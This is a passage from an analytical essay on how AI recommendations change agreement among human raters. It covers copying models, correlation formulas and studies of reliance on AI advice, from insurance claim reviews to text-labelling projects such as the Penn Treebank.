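If reviewers copy the AI half the time, each reviewer's answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's but only 0.25 with a colleague's. If they copy it a fifth of the time, the correlations are 0.2 and 0.04. When both answers are equally common, a correlation of 0.04 means that two reviewers agree on 52% of claims instead of 50%, and few studies are large enough to detect that difference.

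Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, proves the r² result by a longer route that also works when answer frequencies differ. Let p be the share of claims that everyone refers, including the AI. A reviewer refers a claim with probability p + r(1 − p) if the AI refers it, and p − rp if the AI pays it. Once the AI's answer is fixed, the two reviewers act separately, so the chance that both refer is:

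p × [p + r(1 − p)]² + (1 − p) × (p − rp)² = p² + r²p(1 − p)

Two reviewers who answered independently would both refer with probability p². The excess over p², r²p(1 − p), is the covariance between the two reviewers' answers. Dividing it by the variance of a single reviewer's answers, p(1 − p), gives r².

If the AI and the reviewers would refer different shares of claims, the covariance is r² times the variance of the AI's answers, regardless of how often the reviewers would refer claims unaided. The correlation, however, depends on who refers more. Suppose reviewers copy the AI half the time, so r² is 0.25. If they would refer 10% of claims unaided and the AI refers 50%, the correlation is 0.30. If they would refer 50% unaided and the AI refers 10%, it is 0.11. If the AI recommended paying every claim, the correlation would stay at 0, for the same reason that kappa fell to 0 in the previous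 section's example.

### When people already agree

Reviewers usually agree somewhat before they see any advice, because they see the same evidence. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, notes that the opinion leader in these models can just as well be an outside factor, such as the quality of the evidence in court. Shared evidence and a shared recommendation can therefore produce the same pattern of agreement in a group's answers.

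Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two raters' unaided answers, and c the correlation between a rater's unaided answer and the AI's. The examples below use ρ = 0.6 and c = 0.3. Those values would arise, for instance, if half of all claims were fraudulent, each reviewer were right about 89% of the time, and the AI were right about 69% of the time. This assumes that their errors are unrelated and that each is as accurate on honest claims as on fraudulent ones.

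A reviewer still matches the AI perfectly when copying, but now also has a correlation of c with it on the other claims:

correlation with the AI = r + (1 − r)c

For two reviewers, there are three situations:

| Who copies the AI | Share of claims | Correlation on those claims |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − r)² | ρ |
| Only one of them | 2r(1 − r) | c |
| Both | r² | 1 |

When only one of them copies, the comparison is between the AI's answer and the other reviewer's unaided answer, so the correlation is c. Adding up the rows gives:

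correlation between raters = (1 − r)²ρ + 2r(1 − r)c + r²

At r = 0.3, agreement is 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.51, which is lower than the 0.6 the reviewers had without the AI. At r = 0.6, it is 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.3 + 0.36 = 0.60, the same as without the AI.

| Probability of copying (r) | Correlation with the AI | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
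| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agreement falls at first because, when copying is rare, a reviewer who copies is usually paired with one who does not. The reviewer who copies gives up an answer that the other would probably have shared and takes one that the other is less likely to share. Both reviewers copy often enough to make up for this only when copying is common.

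The insurer's reviewers would be copying the AI on 60% of claims, but the correlation would be 0.60 in both the old files and the new ones, so the insurer might conclude that they were ignoring it. Many of the copied answers would match what the reviewer thought anyway, but if the possible answers were equally common, the AI would still have changed 21% of all answers.

The dip occurs whenever c is lower than ρ. The correlation between raters is lowest at

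r = (ρ − c) ÷ (1 + ρ − 2c)

and returns to its starting value at twice that r. At the lowest point, raters agree with the AI exactly as much as they agree with one another, as the table shows at 0.51. This holds for any values of ρ and c in the model. As long as raters agree with one another more than with the AI, a little more copying drives them apart, and once they agree with the AI more than with one another, it brings them together.

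If c equals ρ, there is no dip, but agreement still rises slowly at first. If both are 0.6 and raters copy the AI on 30% of claims, the correlation between raters rises only to 0.64, while their correlation with the AI rises to 0.72. Some text labelling may be close to this case. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between language models and human annotators closely tracked agreement among the humans, on both more and less reliable tasks. If c is higher than ρ, as it can be when the AI is more accurate than the raters, agreement rises faster from the start.

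Other tasks have a lower c. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that human and AI judgements were related but not highly correlated. Whether agreement would dip also depends on ρ, because agreement can't fall far if people rarely agree to begin with.

### Working back to the amount of copying

Karge also uses the simple formula in reverse. If the correlation between voters is r², its square root is the probability of following the leader. This calculation needs only the raters' answers, but it overestimates copying when people already agree for other reasons. Reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 who had never seen an AI would appear to copy one 77% of the time.

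Knowing ρ and c helps, but it may still leave two answers. In the example, a correlation of 0.55 between raters fits both r = 0.1 and r = 0.5. The correlation with the AI is 0.37 in one case and 0.65 in the other, so it settles the matter. It also gives r directly:

r = (correlation with the AI − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This is the switching rate from the previous section, with correlations in place of percentages, and a control group can again supply c.

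*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar copying model to detect workers who are paid to label data but secretly submit a language model's answers. In the simplest version, a worker reports an honest answer with some probability and otherwise gives a random answer or the language model's.

Zhang and colleagues look for agreement between workers that the language model's labels cannot explain. They measure how often two workers give the same answer to the same question, then subtract how often their answers match across two different questions that the language model labeled the same way. Workers who only copy the language model agree equally often in both comparisons, so they score about zero. Workers who noticed something in the question agree more often when the question is the same.

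In the copying model, a simple way to apply this idea is to subtract the squared correlation with the AI from the correlation between raters:

agreement beyond the AI = (1 − r)² × (ρ − c²)

With ρ = 0.6 and c = 0.3, this falls from 0.51 without copying to 0.25 at r = 0.3 and 0.08 at r = 0.6. Unlike the plain correlation between raters, it doesn't rise again as copying increases. It needs a baseline, since a low value could also mean that the raters never had much in common.

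The approach is less reliable if people form their own opinion before deciding whether to copy. For instance, a worker might answer "yes" whenever either their own answer or the language model's is "yes". Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting such strategies may require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth, but they consider the strategies impractical for workers who just want to save effort. Insurance reviewers are different, because a careful reviewer is supposed to weigh the AI's answer against their own.

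### One case at a time

The dip is easiest to see on a single claim. Suppose the AI recommends paying a claim that 90% of a large group of reviewers would refer. If a share x of the group gives the AI's answer, two randomly chosen reviewers agree with probability:

pairwise agreement = x² + (1 − x)²

At the start, x is 0.1, so agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Agreement falls as reviewers switch to "pay", because each one leaves a large majority to join a small minority.

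| Share of opponents who switch | Share of all reviewers who match the AI | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.82 |
| One third | 40% | 0.52 |
| Four ninths | 50% | 0.50 |
| Two thirds | 70% | 0.58 |
| Eight ninths | 90% | 0.82 |
| All | 100% | 1.00 |

Agreement returns to 0.82 only after eight out of nine opponents have changed their minds. By then the group has gone from 90% against paying to 90% in favour, but the statistic is the same for both. The insurer's file 2, where the number of agreeing pairs fell from ten to four, was on the falling side of this curve.

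When the AI recommends the majority's answer, every switch to that answer raises agreement, but when it recommends the minority's answer, switches can lower agreement. Averaging over many cases can therefore hide these changes because the rises and falls can cancel out. Suppose 90% of reviewers give the same unaided answer on every claim, and the AI recommends that answer on four claims out of five and the opposite on the fifth. If half of the reviewers who disagree with the AI switch, agreement rises from 0.82 to about 0.91 on the first four claims and falls to about 0.51 on the fifth. Average agreement over all five rises only from 0.82 to 0.825, while the share of answers that match the AI rises from 74% to 87%.

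Dividing the cases by whether the AI agreed with most unaided raters is therefore more informative. Reliance should raise agreement between people in the cases where it did. In the other cases, reliance should lower agreement unless it is very strong.

### Advice about numbers

Numerical estimates behave differently, because a rater can move part of the way towards the AI. If every rater gives the advice the same weight w, then:

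final estimate = (1 − w) × initial estimate + w × advice

The last term is the same for everyone, so it drops out when one rater's estimate is subtracted from another's. What remains is 1 − w times the original difference. The spread shrinks by the same factor:

final spread = (1 − w) × initial spread

A weight of 0.8, for example, leaves a fifth of the spread. Advice never widens this group's spread, however far it is from their estimates, and it narrows the spread just as much if it is badly wrong. The researcher could calculate w from the spread alone.

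That calculation depends on everyone using the same weight. Suppose instead that each rater has their own weight, and that the weights are independent of the initial estimates. Let σ be the initial spread and d the distance from the group's initial mean to the advice. A rater's initial distance from the advice is made up of d, which everyone shares, and the rater's own deviation from the group's mean. A rater who gives the advice weight w keeps a fraction 1 − w of each part.

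What is left of the raters' own deviations contributes E[(1 − w)²]σ² to the final variance, where E stands for the average over raters. The shared distance d contributes nothing if the weights are equal, since everyone then keeps the same amount of it. If the weights differ, raters who follow the AI closely end up in a different place from those who don't, which adds Var(w)d², where Var(w) is the variance of the weights. The two contributions are uncorrelated, so:

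final variance = E[(1 − w)²]σ² + Var(w)d²

The table applies this to a group with an initial spread of 10. The average weight is 0.5 in every row.

| How raters weigh the advice | Final spread if the advice equals the group's mean | Final spread if the advice is 40 away |
|---|---|---|
| All use 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Half use 0, half use 1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

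In the last row, half of the raters stay around their old mean and the other half all give the AI's number, which is 40 away from that mean. The group's spread more than doubles. When a group splits in half this way, its spread grows whenever the advice is more than about 14 from the initial mean, or 1.4 times the initial spread.

An average weight near 0.5, like the pathology experts' in *Stuck on Suggestions*, could therefore occur with either a narrower or a wider spread. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, people who saw the machine's price predictions gave more consistent final estimates than people who reviewed their estimates without help. Under the model, we would expect this if the predictions were not too far from people's own estimates, or if different people gave them similar weight.

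The result also depends on who follows the advice. Suppose four reviewers value a claim at 4, 6, 10 and 12 thousand dollars, and the AI's estimate is 14 thousand. The standard deviation of the reviewers' values is about 3,650 dollars. If only the two nearest reviewers adopt the AI's estimate, perhaps because it seems more plausible to them, the answers become 4, 6, 14 and 14 thousand, and the standard deviation rises to about 5,260 dollars. If only the two furthest adopt it, the answers become 14, 14, 10 and 12 thousand, and the standard deviation falls to about 1,910 dollars. The average weight on the advice is 0.5 in both cases, because two of the four reviewers adopt it.

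### Copying on the same cases

The yes-or-no model has so far assumed that reviewers are equally likely to copy on every claim. But people probably copy more on difficult claims, or when the AI seems confident. Reviewers will then tend to copy on the same claims, even if they never speak to one another.

Software engineers have studied a closely related problem. In some safety-critical systems, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs fail independently, as engineers had hoped, only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs tend to fail on the same ones, even if the programmers worked without any contact.

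Their calculation applies directly to copying. Let the probability of copying vary from claim to claim, with mean r and variance v. On a given claim, the chance that both reviewers copy is the square of that claim's probability. Averaged over all claims, this is:

chance that both copy = r² + v

If reviewers' unaided answers are unrelated, the correlation between two reviewers equals the probability that both copy the AI. When each reviewer copies with probability 0.5 on every claim, the correlation with the AI is 0.5 and the correlation between reviewers is 0.25. If they instead copy with probability 0.9 on half of the claims and 0.1 on the other half, the correlation with the AI is still 0.5, but the correlation between reviewers rises to 0.41. If they all copied on half of the claims and never on the others, it would be 0.5.

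When reviewers already tend to agree, the same amount of copying can lower or raise the correlation between them, depending on whether they copy on the same claims. With ρ = 0.6, c = 0.3 and r = 0.3 as before, copying at random lowers it from 0.60 to 0.51. If all reviewers copy on the same 30% of claims, they match perfectly on those and keep a correlation of 0.6 on the rest, so the overall correlation is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. This assumes that the 30% are otherwise typical. If they are the difficult claims, where the correlation without AI advice was 0.25, against 0.75 on the rest, the overall correlation is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.83.

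Reviewers agree with each other less when they copy the AI on different claims. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Similarly, one reviewer might copy the AI on every injury claim and another on every property claim. If each type makes up half of all claims, and the reviewers' unaided answers are unrelated to each other's and to the AI's, each reviewer's answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, but the two reviewers' answers are uncorrelated.

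### Looking at every pair

Five reviewers form ten pairs, and most studies report one figure for all ten, usually an average. Suppose two reviewers copy the AI on every claim, the other three never copy, and unaided answers are unrelated. One pair then has a correlation of 1 and the other nine have 0, so the average is 0.1. Five reviewers who each copied on 32% of claims would also average about 0.1. The insurer might want to speak to the two who copy in the first group, whereas no one stands out in the second. It would need the ten separate correlations to tell the two cases apart.

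The separate figures can also reveal how much each person copies. If reviewers have different probabilities of copying, the correlation between any two is the product of their probabilities. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.72, A and C 0.36, and B and C 0.32. Then:

A's probability of copying = √(0.72 × 0.36 ÷ 0.32) = 0.9

In the same way, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.4. The calculation uses none of the AI's recommendations.

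This method requires unaided answers to be unrelated, which is a serious obstacle. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern among advisers who do not copy anyone. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, the covariance between two advisers' answers is proportional to the product of two numbers, each measuring one adviser's accuracy. Parisi and colleagues use this to rank advisers without knowing any correct answers. In the example, the figures are the same whether the common source is the truth or the AI, so A could be the reviewer who is right most often or the one who copies most.

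The pattern is more complicated when both sources affect the answers. Parisi and colleagues consider a "cartel", a subgroup whose members all aim at some target other than the truth. A single set of numbers, one per adviser, then no longer explains the covariances, and two sets are needed. Reviewers who follow an AI are in effect such a cartel, though an unintentional one. If only some of them follow it, or if they follow it to different degrees, a second source may show up in the pairwise figures. People who trained together might produce the same pattern, so a researcher would still have to identify the source, for example by comparing reviewers who receive different advice. If all the reviewers are equally accurate and copy equally often, all ten figures are the same and provide no more information than their average.

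*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much an overall figure can miss. The study tested many versions of a program written by AI coding agents and measured how much each pair's failures overlapped on the same inputs. Most versions never failed, but the pairwise figures revealed groups that failed together. These groups spanned agents and programming languages, so sorting the versions by either would not have found them. The overall test for shared failures gave a weaker result for all the versions together than for those in a single language, because the full set was more varied.

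Kaniovski points out that, with three or more voters, individual answer rates and pairwise correlations usually do not determine how often each combination of votes occurs. Five reviewers can produce 32 combinations of "pay" and "refer", but their five answer rates, their ten pairwise correlations and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 provide only 16 equations for the 32 probabilities.

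For example, suppose the two answers are equally common and reviewers' unaided answers are independent. In one group of five, each reviewer independently copies the AI on half of the claims. In another, all five copy it on the same quarter of the claims and answer the rest unaided. Any two reviewers in the same group have answers with a correlation of 0.25, although the first group copies twice as much. But all five reviewers agree on about 24% of claims in the first group and 30% in the second, so the group that copies less is unanimous more often.

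## Experiments on estimates and decisions

Experimenters have to infer copying from people's answers, whereas a mathematical model takes the probability of copying as an input. Experimenters usually compare people's answers with the AI's answers or the correct ones, not with one another. But the apartment-price experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also measured how far apart people's estimates were.

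### Revising apartment prices

Participants reviewed their first estimates under one of five procedures. Those who saw a statistical model's price predictions revised 67% of their estimates, and those who reviewed without help revised 29%. The revisions made without help hardly brought people's estimates closer together. Inconsistency fell by about $2,000 after unaided review and by about $122,000 after the model's advice. The advice also improved accuracy by about $105,000, so in this case people converged on better answers.

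Inconsistency is the distance from the mean estimate, so a few extreme guesses can have a large effect on it. Suppose five people value an apartment at $500,000, $600,000, $700,000, $800,000 and $1,400,000. The mean is $800,000, and the average distance from it is $240,000. If only the last person changes their answer, to $800,000, the average distance falls to $104,000, even though the other four estimates are unchanged. A fall of $122,000 could come from many people moving moderately towards the model's prediction or from a smaller number giving up wild guesses.

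The inconsistency score also depends on whose estimates go into the mean. If everyone who sees the advice answers $900,000, each of them has an inconsistency of zero when the mean is taken within their group. But if the mean also includes people who didn't see the advice, and comes to $700,000, each person who saw it scores $200,000, because the score now includes the distance between the groups as well as any disagreement within them.

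The most informative comparison is with a procedure that showed people pairs of their own estimates whose order went against the majority's. For example, someone who had priced a studio above a two-bedroom apartment, when most people had done the opposite, would see both estimates together. Nobody told them which price to change or what to change it to. Inconsistency still fell by about $26,000, roughly a fifth of the fall with machine advice and 13 times the fall with plain review. People also revised more of their estimates than in the plain review, and their final estimates were more accurate.

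These people became more consistent even though they never saw a recommended price and so could not have adopted one. By the definition of reliance used so far, they did not rely on a recommendation, and a switch fraction or a weight of advice would be meaningless for them.

They did share an influence, however, because the choice of pairs depended on the majority's ordering. Each pair therefore hinted at what other people thought. Someone who reversed the order of two prices would usually move closer to the majority, even without knowing why the pair had been chosen. The result shows that people can converge without a recommended answer, but not that they would do so without any common guidance.

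An ordinary recommendation may work partly in the same way. If an AI values a claim at ten times a reviewer's figure, the reviewer may notice a misplaced decimal point and correct it without giving any weight to the AI's number. If several reviewers correct the same error, their estimates will converge. But the pairs and the predictions drew attention to different estimates, so subtracting the $26,000 from the $122,000 would not isolate the effect of reliance.

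An organisation could also use the pairs where no correct answer is available, because they require only other people's estimates, whereas a price model has to be trained on real prices.

Before the main experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran a pilot in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The machine advice was right only 58% of the time. It made people agree with each other more on some cases and less on others. The copying model would produce this pattern if the advice sometimes matched the majority's view and sometimes opposed it.

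### How much convergence to expect

Most experiments on yes-or-no decisions do not report how often people agree with one another, but their results sometimes allow a rough estimate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. It compared AI advice with an alternative in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides when the two disagree.

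People and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. When the AI's advice contradicted their answer, people switched to it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. The AI was right in about three-fifths of these disagreements, so people switched in about 29% of them overall.

When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tie-breaker, who never saw the AI's answer, gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time if it was right and 53% of the time if it was wrong, or about 64% overall. This was more than twice the rate for people who had seen the AI's answer and already held the opposite view. A researcher who measured reliance by counting matches on these cases would have found more apparent reliance among the tie-breakers, even though they had not relied on the AI.

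These figures also show how often unaided people agreed with one another. Out of 100 cases, the first person and the AI agree on about 67 and disagree on 33. The second person agrees with the AI on 21 of the disputed cases and with the first person on the other 12. If the second person also matches the AI on 67 cases overall, both people match it on 67 − 21 = 46. The two people therefore agree with each other on 46 + 12 = 58 cases, fewer than the 67 on which each agrees with the AI.

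Under the copying model, advice should then bring people closer together from the start. If each person switches in 29% of disagreements, regardless of the case, agreement with the AI rises from 67% to about 77%, and agreement between people rises from 58% to about 65%:

0.71² × 58% + 2 × 0.29 × 0.71 × 67% + 0.29² × 100% ≈ 65%

This average is only a guide, because it covers tasks as different as classifying beer reviews and finding lesions during a colonoscopy. But it suggests that ordinary reliance would raise inter-rater agreement by several percentage points, an increase that could easily go undetected in a study with few raters or cases.

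### When several AIs give advice

People who consult more than one AI can see whether the AIs agree. *More Isn't Always Better* tested how this affects people's reliance on the advice. In its first study, 260 people each judged 50 cases. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

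The number of AIs had little effect on reliance. In the reoffending task, people matched the AIs' majority on 80% of cases with one AI and 85% with five, but the switch fraction did not rise significantly. Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect, as the table shows for panels of three.

| | Final answers that match the majority | Switches to the majority's answer | Correct initial answers kept against a wrong majority |
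|---|---|---|---|
| Income, AIs unanimous | 97% | 84% | 21% |
| Income, AIs split | 73% | 44% | 60% |
| Reoffending, AIs unanimous | 91% | 56% | 42% |
| Reoffending, AIs split | 70% | 28% | 75% |
| Dating, AIs unanimous | 93% | 63% | 32% |
| Dating, AIs split | 67% | 35% | 65% |

People were far more likely to switch when the AIs were unanimous, including when the AIs were all wrong. But the first column exaggerates how much this switching contributed to agreement. If nobody abandoned an answer that the majority supported, the figures imply that people's initial answers already matched a unanimous panel on about 80% of cases and the majority of a split panel on only 50% to 60%, probably because the cases on which the AIs agreed were easier. The gap in agreement was therefore about as wide before people saw the advice as afterwards, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect of unanimity,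 which the switch fraction shows clearly.

In panels of five, a single dissenting AI reduced switching from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The drop in the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. With three AIs against two, people switched in only 21% to 30% of disagreements, and their accuracy did not improve over their initial answers.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in a question-answering experiment in which two AIs helped teams of people. Teams switched answers more readily when the AIs agreed, and more often failed to use correct advice when the AIs disagreed.

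*More Isn't Always Better* compared each person's answers with the majority answer of the AIs that person saw, so none of these figures measures agreement between people. It drew a separate panel of AIs for each participant, which means two people judging the same defendant could see different advice.

If two people had seen the same advice, how often each agreed with it would set a minimum for how often they agreed with each other. On a yes-or-no question, two people who each match the same recommendation in 97% of cases must agree with each other in at least 94%. If each matches it in 73%, they could agree with each other in anywhere from 46% to 100% of cases, depending on how often they reject the same recommendations. Agreement with the AI is therefore a good guide to agreement between people only when agreement with the AI is very high.

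Adding AIs also makes unanimity rarer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel of independent, equally accurate advisers would look divided, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel would look divided on about 61% of questions. By the same arithmetic, three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on 37% of questions, and five on 17%.

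Larger panels may therefore weaken convergence, since people follow a divided panel less often. But AIs trained on similar data are rarely independent, and Sasahara and colleagues point out that shared errors can make a panel unanimously wrong more often than independent errors would. The decision trees in *More Isn't Always Better* all learned from the same few hundred cases, and most participants who had first answered correctly gave up their answer when three of those trees contradicted them.

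### Evidence or pressure

People may follow a unanimous panel because they treat its agreement as evidence, or because they feel pressure to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* asked participants afterwards how pushy and intelligent the AIs seemed, and compared these ratings with how often participants switched. Only three of 18 correlations were significant, one for pressure and two for intelligence. About one would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence for either explanation. In its second study, another 88 people saw panels of three AIs with human names, faces and a conversational tone. These panels did not significantly change reliance.

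*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. The experiment measured how close people's answers to moral dilemmas came to a solution suggested by other people, by an AI, or by an AI that gave its reasoning. People conformed about as much to the AI that gave its reasoning as to other people.

But about 56% of the spoken answers from people under human influence differed markedly from those they wrote privately on individual forms at the same time, compared with 2.6% in the group that saw the AI's reasoning and 0.8% in the group that saw only its advice. This suggests that human influence often changed what people were willing to say in front of others without changing what they thought. Whether raters answer in a meeting or on a private form therefore matters for a study of convergence, because raters in a meeting may be agreeing out of politeness to one another,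 with or without an AI.

### Second opinions

A second opinion from another source can reduce the influence of a shared recommendation. *Does More Advice Help?* tested this with people who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first of three experiments, all 428 participants judged the same 20 reviews and saw the same AI's prediction for each, 15 of which were correct. A control group saw only the AI's predictions, while three other groups also saw another person's judgements.

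The second opinions came from 34 people who had earlier classified the reviews without the AI. The researchers selected those whose answers matched the AI's on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, and showed each group of participants second opinions from one of these three sets.

People followed the AI less often when they saw a second opinion, and less still when that opinion disagreed with the AI more often. They accepted fewer wrong predictions but also rejected more correct ones, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer and felt more confident when they were right. The results were much the same in a second experiment, with 516 people, whether the second opinion supposedly came from another person or from another AI.

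In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its correct ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. These participants were also self-selected, although the researchers compared them with similar people who had not had the option.

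This experiment is close to ideal for studying convergence, since hundreds of people judged the same cases with the same AI recommendation, and 34 others judged those cases unaided. Their answers would be enough to calculate inter-rater agreement with and without the AI, but the study instead measured matches with the AI, accuracy, time and confidence.

A second opinion would not necessarily reduce agreement between people, even if it made them rely less on the AI. In the first experiment, the second opinion on each review came from one of three people chosen at random, so participants could see different ones, which would tend to make their answers differ. If they had all seen the same second opinion, they might have converged on it instead of on the AI's advice.

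### Convergence before the advice appears

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) combined experiments with a mathematical model and simulations, and found that people who received AI advice gave increasingly similar answers. Individuals became more accurate, but they contributed less of the knowledge that the AI lacked. The researchers suggest personalising the advice so that it does not influence everyone in the same way.

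Repeated advice can influence people's predictions even on cases where they have not yet seen it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people made an initial prediction, and some were then always shown an algorithm's risk assessment. During the experiment, this group's initial predictions came to imitate the algorithm's earlier assessments. Other participants received advice only when the system predicted that it would help. They made more accurate predictions, kept more of the strengths of human judgement and responded more to the advice they did receive.

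Such learning leaves people fewer chances to switch, so counting switches understates the algorithm's influence. But people's initial answers would probably agree with each other more, because they have all learned from the same source. Comparing them with the answers of people who had never used the algorithm could reveal this increase.

### A null result in college admissions

People at work may give a score much less weight than participants in an experiment do. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the predicted probability of admission. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different historical data, and the models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants.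 For each application, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities to consider. The university offered the score as a rough signal of which applications to read first, not as a recommendation to admit or reject.

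Officers always saw a score, and the experiment varied which one. It did not measure agreement between officers. Having any score might have changed how they worked, for instance by leading them to spend more time on the same applications. But if officers at this university had begun to agree more after the scores were introduced, it would probably not have been because they adopted the particular scores they saw.

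## Experiments on labelling text

Unlike most of the experimenters in the previous section, researchers who have text labelled routinely report how closely the labellers agree. They use the labels, such as the part of speech of each word in a newspaper or the topics of an interview, to train and test language software. There is no answer key, so several people label the same text independently and the researchers compare the results. If two people choose the same label, they most likely both based it on the text. High agreement therefore suggests that the instructions are clear and that another team would produce similar labels. Researchers also use it to estimate the best score that a program could reasonably achieve.

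All of this depends on the raters working independently. *Thomson* (2026), which includes a template for expert labelling projects, treats it as essential that raters label independently before any discussion. When two people edit the same machine output, their labels may match because both left the machine's label unchanged.

### Correcting a tagger

*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English with grammatical labels. A program called a tagger first labelled each word with a part of speech, and people then corrected the labels. At the start of the project, four raters with graduate training in linguistics compared this method with labelling from scratch. Each rater labelled four texts of 2,000 words by hand and then corrected the tagger's output on four others.

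| | From scratch | Correcting the tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 92.8% | 95.9% |
| The same, without one unusual text | – | 96.5% |
| Words that differ from a benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |

The unusual text was full of placeholders for chemical and other formulas, which the instructions did not cover.

Marcus and colleagues wrote that consistency "tells us nothing about the validity of the annotators' corrections", so they also compared the labels with a benchmark. Correcting also did better on this comparison, but the comparison favoured it in several ways. The raters always corrected after they had labelled by hand, so they had more practice, and their training had included 15 hours of correcting and only six of labelling from scratch. The benchmark was also a hand-corrected version of labels from the Brown Corpus, an older collection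 that had been used to train the tagger. Raters who were influenced by the tagger may therefore have moved closer to the benchmark as well.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of common errors. If two raters who are both wrong about a word always give it the same wrong label, the share of words with a common error is the error rate minus half the disagreement rate. That is 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8% when raters labelled from scratch and 4.0 − 2.05 = 1.95% when they corrected the tagger's labels. Common errors hardly changed, while errors made by only one of the two raters fell from 3.6% to about 2%. On this estimate, the tagger raised both agreement and accuracy by reducing individual slips, but about half of the remaining errors were common to both raters, so comparing their labels could not reveal them.

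### Two parsers and two versions of the truth

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether people who correct a program's output end up with labels that resemble it. They used parsers, programs that identify, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on and its grammatical role. Five students with two months of training and five months of experience worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English.

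For each sentence, one student labelled it from scratch and a second checked the result. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The students did not know whether the labels they were correcting came from a person or a program. They also had to mark every word as approved or changed, which was meant to stop them from passively accepting the existing labels.

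This produced three sets of labels for the same sentences. The table shows each parser's score when each set was treated as correct. The score is the share of words for which the parser gives both the right dependency and the right role.

| Labels used as the truth | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| People correcting Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| People correcting RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

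The two parsers scored equally well against labels that people had made without them, but each beat the other on labels made from its own output. The students must have kept many labels they would not have chosen themselves. Each parser also scored higher on labels made from the other's output than on those made by people alone, because the two parsers shared some labelling tendencies.

The fifth student judged the places where the sets differed, without knowing where each label came from. The judges preferred the people-only labels to the Turbo-based ones in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and to the RBG-based ones in 57% to 61%. The preference was 74% to 85% where a student had approved a label that only one of the parsers had proposed, but only 52% to 58% where both had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people should review the labels on which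 several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch.

The judges' verdict does not necessarily contradict the Penn Treebank experiment, because two students had worked on each people-only label and only one on each corrected parser label. The result shows that two people without a parser did better than one person with a parser, but not whether one person working from scratch would also have done better.

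Berzak and colleagues also warn that starting raters from the same parser labels can create both spurious agreement and spurious disagreement. Raters who would have chosen different labels appear to agree if they both leave the parser's label alone, while those who would have chosen the same label can appear to disagree if only one of them corrects the parser. This spurious disagreement causes the dip in the copying model.

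To measure agreement without this problem, they had pairs of students label 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and a different reviewer then checked each version. Agreement on parts of speech rose from 94.8% before the review to 95.7% after it, close to the 96.5% from the Penn Treebank experiment. Experience and a separate check can therefore produce nearly as much agreement as a shared tagger. Automatic taggers had long scored above 97% on the Penn Treebank, higher than the agreement between people. One reason may be that the Treebank's labels began as a tagger's output.

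### Experts with a control group

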